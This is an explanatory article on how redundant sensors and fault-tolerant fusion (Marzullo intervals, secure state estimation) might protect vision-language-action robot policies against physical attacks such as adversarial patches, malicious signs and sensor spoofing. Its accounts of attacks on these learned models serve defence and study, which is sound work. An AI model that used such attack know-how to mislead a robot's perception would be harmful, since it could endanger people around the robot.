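# Can redundant sensors protect vision-language-action robots from physical attacks?

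## Vision-language-action robots, their sensors and physical attacks

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned model that turns camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own joint readings directly into movements. Researchers use these policies mainly for robot arms that pick up, sort or fold things, and increasingly for mobile and humanoid robots. The policy gets most of its information from the cameras, so anyone who can change what they record, or disturb a sensor from outside, may be able to change what the robot does. Engineers have long guarded against faulty sensors by installing more than one, and two bodies of theory prove that an estimate stays correct as long as only a limited number of sensors give false readings. It is far less clear how much of that protection carries over to a robot controlled by a single learned model.

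### What a VLA policy receives and returns

Developers start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They train it further on recorded demonstrations, in which a person usually steers the robot through a task, until it outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the format in symbols that amount to this:

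oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]  →  Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …]

At time t, the observation oₜ contains the images Iₜ from one or more cameras, the instruction ℓₜ and the joint readings qₜ (proprioception). The policy returns an action chunk Aₜ, a short sequence of future movements computed together.

Some policies use only part of this format. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. The original model takes one image and the instruction, and returns a single action instead of a chunk. The action has seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. It has no second camera or joint readings, so anything that corrupts the image corrupts everything the model receives about the scene.

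π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has more to work with. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, gave it two or three images, a command and the joint angles. A single UR5e arm carried one camera on its wrist and had another looking over its shoulder; the two-armed robots had a camera on each wrist and, in most setups, a fixed one at the base. The model returns 50 actions at a time, of which the robot runs only the first part. Arms that take 20 actions per second run 16 of them (0.8 seconds) before the model looks again, and robots that take 50 per second run 25 (half a second).

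*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) adapts OpenVLA to nearly the same format. The resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, takes several camera views and joint readings as input and returns chunks of actions. Each view becomes 256 vectors and the joint readings become one more. The network computes the movement from a single sequence that combines these vectors with the words of the instruction. The number of vectors is a poor guide to an input's influence, because the network learns during training how much weight to give each input. The design does not require the network to estimate the gripper's position separately from each sensor or to compare such estimates.

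OpenVLA-OFT is thus an end-to-end policy, a single learned mapping from raw sensor data to actions. A modular system first estimates quantities such as position or distance, then feeds them to a separate controller. Classical sensor fusion methods check those intermediate estimates. An end-to-end policy can only learn to weigh one sensor against another from its training data, and demonstrations recorded with working sensors provide little training signal for this.

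Newer models use the same format. *Rho* (2026), for instance, takes camera views, an instruction and the robot's state and outputs a chunk of actions. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLA policies observe only the current moment. Processing long histories takes computing time, and policies that learn from them can come to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. However, a policy that observes only the current moment has no earlier readings to compare with the current ones.

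### Why small errors grow

A policy that learns by imitation is trained only on situations the demonstrator encountered. In use, its own actions determine its next observations. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the next image shows the gripper in a position that few demonstrations included. The policy's next action is likely to be worse there, and the drift continues.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator met, the task lasts T steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The T is squared because a mistake can occur at any step and spoil all the steps that follow. With one error per thousand steps and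 a task of 200 steps, mistakes that affected only their own step would add at most 0.2 on average, whereas the bound allows 40. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

Robot arms may do even worse, because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. These are worst cases, and real policies recover from many mistakes. Black and colleagues trained π0 on varied, less polished data partly so that it would learn to recover from them.

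Recent work accepts that action chunks help but disputes the reasoning behind them, that a policy which decides less often has fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that policies which recompute their action at every step, but from a delayed observation, do about as well as chunked ones. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gain to demonstrators acting on things they saw earlier, which a policy with one or two frames of context cannot do. Once they gave policies a long enough context, the advantage of running long chunks vanished and the most reactive policies did best.

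Chunks create a security risk because a robot does not correct itself in the middle of one. A single false reading can therefore steer half a second or more of movement, and that movement affects the next image. The bounds above cover only the policy's own mistakes, but an attacker only has to cause an early error, which the feedback between action and view can then enlarge.

### LIBERO and the task success rate

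Most studies of VLA robustness use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks, each with 50 recorded human demonstrations. VLA studies usually use four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the arm must put a bowl on a plate in varying layouts. Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the goal within the same scene, and Long contains longer tasks. The recordings include a side view, a wrist-camera view and joint readings, but studies differ in how many of these they pass to the policy. Kim and colleagues, for example, gave their policy one image from an external camera unless they stated otherwise.

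A run succeeds when every goal condition is true, such as the bowl being on the plate. The task success rate is the share of runs that succeed. Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 76.5% for OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation.

Such scores are weak evidence of robustness. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moved the objects or modified the tasks slightly, and the success rates of models that had scored above 90% fell sharply. In the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5, a successor of π0, succeeded in 38% of runs, and OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. These failures occurred without any attack, so a drop in success under an attack means little until someone compares it with the drop under a harmless change of similar size, such as a plain sticker in place of an adversarial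 patch.

The success rate also doesn't measure how a run unfolds. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) collected successful runs to look for worse behaviour that the rate may mask. Failed runs need the same scrutiny, because an arm that freezes and an arm that strikes the table both score zero, though only the second is dangerous.

### Changes to the scene and interference with a sensor

A physical adversarial input is a change to the scene, or a signal aimed at a sensor, intended to make the robot misbehave. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical attacks on vision from digital ones, which alter pixel values directly. A physical attacker needs access only to the robot's surroundings, not to its image data.

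Changes to the scene include adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a vision model err, and objects with misleading shapes or textures. Every sensor that observes the altered part of the scene may pick up the change. Interference acts directly on a sensor, either by feeding it a false signal (spoofing) or by drowning out the true one (jamming). Sensors that do not respond to the interfering signal continue to report correctly.

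In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify attacks differently, by the first part of the system that holds something untrustworthy. They class a malicious sign that the camera reads correctly and the model wrongly obeys as an attack on the environment, and light or sound that corrupts the raw signal as an attack on the sensors. This helps locate where an attack enters, but for redundancy the number of sensors that go wrong together matters more. The malicious sign shows a limit of redundancy, because every camera reports it accurately and comparing them reveals no error.

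The number of sensors an attack affects can vary. One beam of light may fall on two neighbouring cameras. A wrist camera's view changes as the arm moves, so a patch that affects one camera at the start of a task may affect two by the end.

### Kinds of redundancy

The simplest form of redundancy is to use several copies of one sensor to measure the same thing. Their readings are easy to compare, and if one copy breaks, the others still work. But the copies share weaknesses, so an input that fools one is likely to fool the others. Several cameras on a robot are not necessarily duplicates. π0's wrist and base cameras see different parts of the workspace, so at a given moment only one may have the bowl in view, which leaves the robot with a single sensor for locating it.

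Different sensors can also measure the same quantity by different physical means. A camera shows where the gripper is, and a computer can also calculate its position from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) bases a defence on this overlap, since a printed patch can mislead the vision model about the arm but cannot alter the arm's physical state. The overlap covers only the robot's own body, because joint sensors do not measure where the bowl is.

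A model of the robot's motion provides a check on sensor readings without extra hardware. The model predicts what a sensor should read now from the last known state and the commands sent since then. If a joint stood at 30 degrees and has turned at 10 degrees per second for half a second, its sensor should show about 35 degrees, so a reading of 50 is suspect. Loads, friction and slipping make predictions inexact, so the check needs a tolerance, and a false reading within it passes. The check also needs a record of the recent past, which most VLA policies do not receive.

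### What a guarantee assumes

Proofs about faulty sensors commonly allow for Byzantine faults, a term from distributed computing. A component with a Byzantine fault may report anything, including values an attacker has picked. Engineers say for short that such a sensor "lies". Assuming Byzantine faults is much harsher than assuming random noise or a sensor that goes silent.

No method works if an attacker corrupts every sensor, so each guarantee has an attack budget, the largest number of corrupted sensors it tolerates. Suppose three sensors measure the same distance and the robot uses the middle reading. If an attacker corrupts one sensor, the middle reading still equals one of the two correct readings or falls between them, whatever false value the attacker chooses. An attacker who corrupts two sensors can set the result to any value, so the attack budget is one. Interval fusion extends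 this idea to sensors that each report a range.

The budget counts corrupted sensors, but a single event can corrupt several of them. This is called a common-cause failure, and it means that agreement between the affected sensors doesn't show that they are right. If one patch in view of three cameras corrupts the distance estimates from all three, it exceeds a budget of one. The theorem is still true, but the robot no longer meets its conditions.

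Many defences for learned systems are empirical, meaning that they have withstood the particular attacks their developers tried. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, such as a patch no larger than a given share of the image, but none outside them. Empirical results are only as strong as the attacks tested, so it matters whether those include adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to get around it. Wang and colleagues include two adaptive attacks in the tests of their empirical defence, but such tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

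The guarantees apply to a VLA robot with several sensors only if two conditions hold. First, a physical attack must corrupt no more sensors than the guarantees allow, but a single object in view of all the cameras could affect every one of them. Second, the policy must use the uncorrupted majority, but an end-to-end design does not ensure that the policy compares its sensors at all.

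## Interval fusion: combining duplicate sensors when some of them lie

Taking the middle of three readings protects a robot from one false sensor, but it treats all three as equally precise and does not show how far off the result may be. In interval fusion, each sensor reports a range of possible values instead of a single value. Marzullo (1990) devised the method in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* for programs that control physical processes such as chemical reactors. It applies to any quantity that several sensors measure at once, such as the distance from a gripper to a bowl.

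### From readings to ranges

Suppose a thermometer shows 20.0 degrees and its maker states an error of at most 0.5. The temperature then lies between 19.5 and 20.5. If the reading is two seconds old and the temperature can change by at most 0.1 degrees per second, the range grows to [19.3, 20.7]. The narrower the range, the more precise the sensor. A sensor is correct if its range contains the true value and faulty if it doesn't, whatever the cause.

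A program that acts on ranges needs a rule for when a range includes both safe and unsafe values. Marzullo gives the example of a vessel whose relief valve must open above a certain pressure. The program can open the valve whenever any value in the range exceeds the limit, and the operators accept that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. Similarly, a robot arm could stop whenever the range for its distance to a person includes an unsafe value. Wider ranges would cause more unnecessary stops.

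### The algorithm and why it works

Suppose n sensors each report an interval for the same quantity, and at most f of them are faulty. The algorithm finds every point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals and returns the smallest interval that contains all of these points.

Four sensors measure the distance to a bowl that is 13 cm away. Three working sensors report [10, 14], [11, 15] and [12, 16], and a faulty one reports [14.5, 18]. The designer has allowed for one faulty sensor, so f = 1 and a point must lie in at least three ranges to qualify. A computer can find these points by sorting the eight endpoints and going through them in order, adding one to a count where a range begins and subtracting one where a range ends. The count reaches three at 12 and drops to two after 14. It returns to three at 14.5, where the faulty sensor's range begins, and drops again after 15. The qualifying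 points form two intervals, [12, 14] and [14.5, 15], and the output is the range that spans both, [12, 15].

The values between 14 and 14.5 cannot be correct, but Marzullo includes them so that the control program receives one continuous range. The faulty sensor has widened that range by a centimetre, but the range still contains the true distance.

The output contains the true value whatever the faulty sensors report, provided there are at most f of them. The true value lies in the range of every honest sensor, and at least n − f sensors are honest. It therefore lies in at least n − f ranges, and the output covers every such point. A smaller interval could miss the true value, because any point in n − f ranges could be the true value if the other f sensors were faulty.

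The output also exposes some faulty sensors, since a range that does not overlap it cannot contain the true value. In the example, the false range overlaps [12, 15], so the fault is not detected. If the faulty sensor had reported [100, 104], the output would have been [12, 14] and the fault would have been detected. The designer can then drop that sensor and reduce both n and f by one.

### How wide the result can get

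An interval that contains the true value may still be useless. Suppose two of four sensors are correct and report [10, 14] and [11, 15], while the two faulty ones both report [100, 104]. With f = 2, a point has to lie in only two of the four ranges. The pieces [11, 14] and [100, 104] both qualify, so the output is [11, 104], which spans them. This interval contains the true value of 13 cm, but a program that uses the midpoint would estimate the bowl's position as 57.5 cm.

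Marzullo's bounds on the width explain what went wrong. At least n − f ranges contain the lower end of the output, and at least n − f contain the upper end. With n sensors in total, at least n − 2f ranges must contain both ends, and each of these is at least as wide as the output. This gives three cases:

- If f is less than a third of n, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of those ranges comes from an honest sensor. The output is no wider than that honest range.
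- If f is at least a third but less than half of n, the output is no wider than some sensor's range, but that sensor may be faulty.
- If f is half of n or more, faulty sensors can make the output as wide as they like.

The number of sensors a designer needs therefore depends on how the sensors can fail. Many sensors always report ranges of a known width, so a range that is too wide reveals a fault, and the designer only needs to keep the faulty sensors below half of the total.

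| How a faulty sensor can behave | Sensors needed | For one fault | For two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports any range, however wide | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| It reports any range up to a known width | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| It fails in a way the system always detects | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later paper by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, shows that as long as f is below half of n, the output is never wider than the two widest honest ranges put together. Each end of the output lies in at least n − f ranges, which is more than f, so at least one of them is honest. All honest ranges contain the true value, so the honest ranges that reach the two ends together cover the whole output. This makes the limit of a third less important, since even past it the output is at most twice as wide as the widest honest range. Once f reaches half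 of n, the output's width is no longer bounded.

### A machine-checked proof, and a problem with jumps

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked the method with PVS, software that verifies formal proofs. The proof assumes that an honest sensor's range contains the true value and that at most f sensors are faulty. It shows that the output always exists and contains the true value. This result holds even against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system, because the assumptions don't involve probabilities or what an attacker knows. The machine check does not cover the bounds on width.

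Rushby also points out a practical weakness: a small change in one sensor can make the output jump. In the four-sensor example, when the false range is [15, 18.5], it touches [11, 15] and [12, 16] at the point 15, and the output is [12, 15]. If the false range moves one millimetre further, to [15.1, 18.6], it no longer touches [11, 15], and the output shrinks to [12, 14], so its upper end moves by a centimetre. In a control system, such a jump can reach the motors as a jolt.

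Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on synchronising clocks, noticed the problem in the 1980s and asked for a function that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which here means that small changes in the inputs cause only correspondingly small changes in the output. Schmid and Schossmaier (2001) found one in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*. Its output runs from the (f + 1)-th largest lower end to the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end. In the example, the lower ends are 10, 11, 12 and 14.5, so the output starts at the second largest, 12. The upper ends are 14, 15, 16 and 18, so it ends at the second smallest, 15. The output stays at [12, 15] when the false range moves to [15.1, 18.6].

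The fused interval still contains the true value because at most f sensors are faulty. At least one of the f + 1 largest lower ends must therefore come from a non-faulty sensor, so it is no greater than the true value. The (f + 1)-th largest lower end is the smallest of that group, so it is also no greater than the true value. By the same argument, the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end is no less than the true value.

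Schmid and Schossmaier's method sometimes returns a wider interval than Marzullo's, here [12, 15] instead of [12, 14]. They prove that any function that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and always returns an interval containing the true value must return one at least as wide as theirs. In the worst case, the two methods perform equally well. For a single best guess, however, the midpoint of Marzullo's interval minimizes the largest possible error. Dropping a sensor once it is exposed as faulty narrows the result again but can also make it jump, so a designer has to choose between a tight estimate and a steady one.

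### The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm (1996) returns the same interval as Marzullo's method, plus the single number that many controllers need. Ao, Wang and colleagues describe the steps in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*. The algorithm cuts the number line wherever the count of overlapping ranges changes and discards every piece that fewer than n − f ranges cover. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining pieces, weighting each by the number of ranges that cover it.

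In the bowl example, the midpoints of [12, 14] and [14.5, 15] are 13 and 14.75. Three ranges cover each piece, so the weights are equal and the estimate is 13.875 cm. The true value is 13 cm, so this estimate is less accurate than the plain midpoint of the output, 13.5 cm. The weights ignore the length of each piece, so the half-centimetre piece created by the faulty sensor counts as much as the two-centimetre piece on which the correct sensors agree.

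The algorithm is designed to keep several computers in agreement. A faulty sensor may send different values to different computers, so they reach different results. Ao and colleagues derive a bound on this disagreement that is smaller than the one for Marzullo's method. With four sensors and one fault, their bound is 30% smaller. If a third of the sensors are faulty, the advantage fades as the number of sensors grows.

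Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) prove in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* that there is a trade-off between accuracy and agreement among computers. In the extreme case, computers agree perfectly because they all return the same constant, whatever the true value is. The analysis assumes that faulty readings are statistically independent of each other and of the true value, which describes broken sensors better than an attacker who coordinates several of them. A robot arm with one computer that reads each sensor once does not have the problem of computers disagreeing.

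### Positions in space

A bowl's position has three coordinates, so a sensor that locates it reports a region of space. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) extends the method to such regions. If every sensor reports a box, the output is the smallest box that covers all points lying in at least n − f of the boxes. The same proof as before shows that the output contains the true position.

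Keeping the output small takes more sensors. The output box has six faces, and for each face up to f of the reported boxes may fall short of it. That leaves at least n − 6f boxes that contain the whole output. To make sure there is at least one, a designer needs 6f + 1 sensors, or 2df + 1 in d dimensions. Tolerating one fault in three dimensions thus takes seven sensors. If the sensors report balls instead of boxes, the requirement is (d + 1)f + 1, which comes to five. (Chew and Marzullo mention four at one point, but their theorem gives five.)

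The π0 robots have only two or three cameras each, far fewer than seven. Fusing each coordinate separately requires fewer sensors. If all the boxes have the same size and orientation, the fused box is no larger than one sensor's box as long as fewer than half the sensors are faulty, in any number of dimensions. If the boxes differ in size, three sensors with one fault still give a range for each coordinate no wider than the two widest correct ranges combined. However, this method loses information, because a sensor whose first coordinate is obviously wrong is still used for the other two unless the designer removes it.

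### Defending against an attacker who knows the system

Ivanov and colleagues use Marzullo's algorithm and study how to limit the damage when an attacker controls the faulty sensors. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm, reads every message on the network connecting the sensors, and wants to make the output interval as wide as possible without being detected. The interval still contains the true value, so the harm is false alarms and needless stops.

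Their first recommendation is to protect the most precise sensors. An attacker who controls only the least precise ones cannot make the worst case worse than it is without an attack, because those sensors report wide ranges even when they are not corrupted. The second is to have the sensors transmit from most to least precise, so that a corrupted precise sensor has to report before the others do. Neither this order nor its reverse is better for every set of readings, but in all the systems they computed, sending the most precise first gave an average output range no wider than the reverse order did. With five sensors whose ranges had widths of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20, two of them corrupted, the average width was 6.71, against 10.32 for the reverse order.

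The third is to use earlier readings. If the quantity can change by at most a known amount between two rounds, an honest sensor's old range, widened by that amount, still contains the true value. The system can therefore intersect each sensor's widened old range with its new one before fusing. For example, if a distance changes by at most 0.5 cm between rounds and an honest sensor reports [11, 15] and then [12, 16], its range narrows to [12, 15.5]. The fused result is never wider than it would be without the history. This works only if the sensors that are honest at the start stay honest. Different sensors may instead be corrupted at different times, for example when a wrist camera moves and a patch comes into view halfway through a task. For such cases, Ivanov and colleagues offer a variant that carries forward the points that qualified in the last round instead of each sensor's range. It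 requires only that no more than f sensors are faulty in any one round.

They tested these ideas on the LandShark, a ground robot that estimates its speed from two wheel encoders, a GPS receiver and a camera. In a simulation of three such robots driving in line at 10 mph, an alarm went off whenever the fused range included a speed of 10.5 mph or more. When the least precise sensor transmitted first, false alarms occurred in 15.29% of runs without history and 2.98% with it. When the most precise sensor transmitted first, there were no alarms with or without history. The test on the real robot used the GPS receiver and both encoders, one of them under attack. The fused range averaged 0.399 m/s wide in the recommended order and 0.652 m/s in the reverse order.

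The order of messages matters because this attacker can read the network. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a table can't read it, so earlier readings are likely to help more than message order against physical attacks on a VLA robot. *Resilient Multidimensional Sensor Fusion Using Measurement History* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee) uses past measurements when fusing sensors that report several dimensions at once.

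### What the proof assumes

Interval fusion requires all sensors to measure the same quantity at the same time. If they measure at different times, the designer must widen their ranges to cover the delay. A camera and the joint sensors can both measure the gripper's position, but the joint sensors can't measure the bowl's. If sensors measure different quantities, the system needs a model that links them. The algorithm combines ranges, so it can't fuse the output of a learned policy that doesn't produce them.

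**Error bounds for honest sensors.** An honest sensor's range must always contain the true value, which requires a bound on the sensor's error. Manufacturers sometimes specify this bound, but often someone has to estimate it. Ivanov and colleagues did so for the LandShark robot's GPS receiver and camera by driving the robot around in the open and recording the largest errors they saw. If a later drive produced a larger error, the honest sensor would count as faulty under the theorem, and the system could tolerate fewer attacked sensors. A generous bound avoids this but widens every fused range. Bounds are harder to set for cameras that locate objects with a neural network, since the error depends on what is in the picture.

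Two lines of work relax this assumption. Park, Ivanov and colleagues allow brief sensor faults that fit a stated model, and use inconsistencies between pairs of sensors to detect attacks that violate it. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) handles noise with unknown bounds. It compares the readings in each group of sensors with the group's average, using groups large enough to include at least one sensor that is not under attack. The average of an attack-free group is off by no more than the largest noise, but because that maximum is unknown, a controller cannot put a range of known width around the average.

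**A limit on the number of faulty sensors.** Marzullo asks for sensors that fail independently, but the proof relies only on a limit on the number of faulty sensors. Independence still matters because it is the usual reason to believe that this number will stay low. If sensors can fail and recover, the limit has to cover every sensor that fails at any time while the system collects one set of readings.

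Suppose three cameras estimate the distance to the bowl, with f = 1, and a patch causes a common-cause failure in two of them. The unaffected camera correctly reports [10, 14] cm, and the other two report [100, 104] cm. Fusion outputs [100, 104] cm, which is wrong by almost a metre but as narrow as a correct camera's range. The test for faulty sensors then flags the unaffected camera.

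## Secure state estimation: using a model of motion to expose false readings

Unlike interval fusion, secure state estimation can combine sensors that measure different quantities, because it relates those quantities through a model of motion. For example, it can check a speed sensor against a position sensor. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many false sensors a system using this method can tolerate.

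### A linear model with attacked sensors

The theory describes the system with two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The state x(t) lists the quantities that determine how the system will move, and u(t) contains the commands sent to it. For an object on a line, the state is its position and speed. The matrix A adds the distance covered in one step to the current position to get the next position, and B determines how a command changes the speed. The vector y(t) contains the sensor readings, and C gives what each sensor would show in a given state. The last term, e(t), is the attack. It has one entry per sensor, which is always zero for a sensor that is not under attack and can take any value at any time for one that is.

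The estimator is given the three matrices, the commands and the readings, but not the state or the attack. The attacker may know everything and may coordinate the attacked sensors. But Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of attacked sensors stays the same while the estimator collects its readings, because an attacker usually needs much longer than that to take over a sensor. This assumption fits hacked sensors better than patches that come into view during a task.

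A system is observable if correct readings from a few successive steps determine its state. A single position sensor makes the object on the line observable. If the sensor shows 10 cm and, one second later, 12 cm, the object's speed must be 2 cm per second.

### Why the state must survive the loss of 2s sensors

Sparse observability is a stricter property. A system is k-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any k sensors. Let s be the number of attacked sensors, which was f in interval fusion. Fawzi and colleagues prove, in effect, that an estimator can recover the state despite any attack on s sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

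To see why s is not enough, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the state undetermined. Then two different states would produce identical readings from all the remaining sensors. Now suppose that s of the removed sensors give readings that fit the first state, and the other s give readings that fit the second. Either state could be the true one, with s sensors giving false readings in each case, and no method can determine which.

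Suppose the system is 2s-sparse observable and two states both explain the readings, each with at most s sensors attacked. Then at most 2s sensors are attacked in one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are unattacked in both, and their readings are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares this with error-correcting codes, which add extra letters to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Each sensor's readings over time count as one letter, so each state produces a word with one letter per sensor. In a k-sparse observable system, the words for any two different states differ in at least k + 1 letters. Changing up to k letters therefore can't turn one valid word into another, so the estimator can detect up to k false sensors.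 It can correct them only if the damaged word is still closer to the right word than to any other, which limits the number of false sensors to fewer than (k + 1)/2.

At least one sensor must remain after 2s are removed, so the number of attacked sensors, s, must be less than half of the total. If half of the sensors are attacked, their readings can fit a false state as well as the other half's readings fit the true one. A better controller does not remove this limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a feedback controller can bring the system to rest fast enough despite every attack on s sensors, the state can be recovered from the readings. For linear systems, this result includes controllers that, like an end-to-end policy, do not estimate the state.

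### Why counting sensors is not enough

Suppose an object starts 10 cm from a wall and moves away at a steady 2 cm per second. A position sensor and a speed sensor each take one reading per second. If neither is under attack, the position sensor reads 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the speed sensor reads 2 cm per second each time.

Three position sensors are enough to recover a robot's position and speed when at most one of them gives false readings, because each sensor can determine both on its own. If two sensors read 10, 12 and 14 cm and the third reads 30, 32 and 34 cm, the first path must be the true one, because the second would require two false sensors.

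A system with one position sensor and two speed sensors cannot tolerate even one compromised sensor. Without the position sensor, the estimator can determine how fast the object moves but not where it started. If the position sensor falsely reports 30, 32 and 34 cm, the change in position matches both speed readings, and the estimate is wrong by 20 cm without any sign of an attack.

With two position sensors and one speed sensor, the estimator detects a single false sensor but cannot always correct for it. If one position sensor reports a path starting at 10 cm and the other reports the same motion starting at 30 cm, one of them must be false, but the speed readings fit both paths, so the estimator cannot identify which.

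| Three sensors on a line | How many can go, whichever they are | Liars it can always detect | Liars it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three position sensors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two position sensors, one speed sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One position sensor, two speed sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the last arrangement, the speed can be estimated correctly when one sensor gives false readings, because all three sensors reveal it. Protection can therefore differ from one part of the state to another. A robot arm's joint sensors cannot locate a bowl, so tolerating one false camera requires at least three cameras that see the bowl.

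The number of false readings a system can tolerate also depends on how it moves. If a spring pulled the object towards the wall, its speed would change at a rate that depended on its position, so a speed sensor could reveal the position. Fawzi and colleagues show that a controller can create a similar effect by making the forces depend on the state in a suitable way. The system can then tolerate false readings from any number of sensors fewer than half. But the controller itself needs uncorrupted readings. In their scenario, a plant has safe wired sensors on site, and a remote monitoring centre receives the same readings over a vulnerable wireless link. The method doesn't help when an attack corrupts the reading at the sensor.

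They also prove that almost all pairs of matrices A and C reach this maximum without any such adjustment, where "almost all" means roughly that matrices filled with random numbers have this property. The matrices of real machines may lack it because they contain many exact zeros, for example where a speed sensor does not respond to position. In their own model of an electricity grid with 35 sensors, the state becomes unrecoverable if an attacker controls one particular sensor, which measures the rotor angle of a generator. Unless someone protects that sensor, the guarantee covers no attacks.

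### Finding the honest sensors

The theorem establishes when recovery is possible, but an estimator still has to identify which sensors to trust. With n sensors, of which at most s are attacked, the direct method checks each group of n − s sensors for a state that fits all of the group's readings. The first state it finds is correct even if the group includes attacked sensors, because at least n − 2s of the group's sensors are unattacked, and their readings alone determine the state.

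With three sensors, one of them compromised, there are three groups to test. With 15 sensors and five compromised, there are 3,003, and with 60 sensors and 20 compromised, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Checking whether a system is sparse observable is comparably hard.

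Mao and colleagues give a fast algorithm for systems in which at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue of A. These eigenvalues describe the basic patterns in which the system moves. For the object on the line, only position sensors count toward this total, so it needs at least 2s + 1 of them. A robot with only a few sensors doesn't need this algorithm, because it can test every group of sensors.

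Fawzi and colleagues replace the search with a convex relaxation, which a computer can solve quickly. Their algorithm minimises the total size of the misfits instead of the number of sensors that do not fit. If three sensors report a fixed distance as 10, 10 and 30 cm, the total misfit is smallest at 10 cm, the middle reading. The method needs a stricter condition to succeed. For every possible difference between two states, any s sensors must together respond less strongly than all the others combined. One unusually sensitive sensor can violate this condition even when the system is 2s-sparse observable.

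In their simulations, a random system with 20 sensors recovered from every attack on up to five of them, although the theorem allows recovery from attacks on up to nine. In the electricity grid, with the critical sensor exempt from attack, recovery worked in every run with up to four attacked sensors and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12. However, the false readings were random numbers, so these rates are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) reports several test cases in which the relaxation returned a wrong state.

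**Satisfiability solvers.** Shoukry and colleagues solve the same exact problem with a more efficient search. A logic solver proposes a set of attacked sensors, and a second program checks whether one state fits the readings of all the others. If none does, the second program looks for a small group of sensors whose readings contradict each other. It adds the rule that at least one sensor in the group is attacked, which excludes every later proposal that treats the whole group as sound. Such a group never needs more than n − 2s + 1 sensors. With n = 15 sensors and s = 5 attacked, the limit is six, whereas the original proposal would have treated at least ten as sound.

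Without noise, this method always finds the correct state of a 2s-sparse observable system. The small groups cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 50 on average compared with excluding one proposal at a time, but the worst-case number of rounds still grows very quickly with the number of sensors.

### What noise changes

Because of noise, even unattacked sensors never agree exactly, so an estimator can't reject a group of sensors for every small mismatch, and a slightly false reading can pass for noise. Mishra and colleagues deal with this by averaging mismatches over time. For each group of n − s sensors, they run a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the state from the model and corrects the prediction with each new reading. They accept the group if the average mismatch between its readings and the filter's estimates over a long period is no larger than noise alone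 would produce. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them attacked, only one of the ten possible groups of three passed, the one with no attacked sensors.

An accepted group may still contain a compromised sensor, but only if its false readings have little effect on average. Mishra and colleagues prove that, in a 2s-sparse observable system, the average squared error is very likely to stay within a small margin of the error from the least informative group of n − s uncompromised sensors. No method can guarantee a lower error, because an attacker can always make s sensors useless, for instance by making them report zero.

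The proof assumes that the noise has a known bell-shaped distribution and that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed. It covers only the average error over a sufficiently long period, so a brief large error can still occur. This is a serious gap for a robot arm, which can hit something within half a second.

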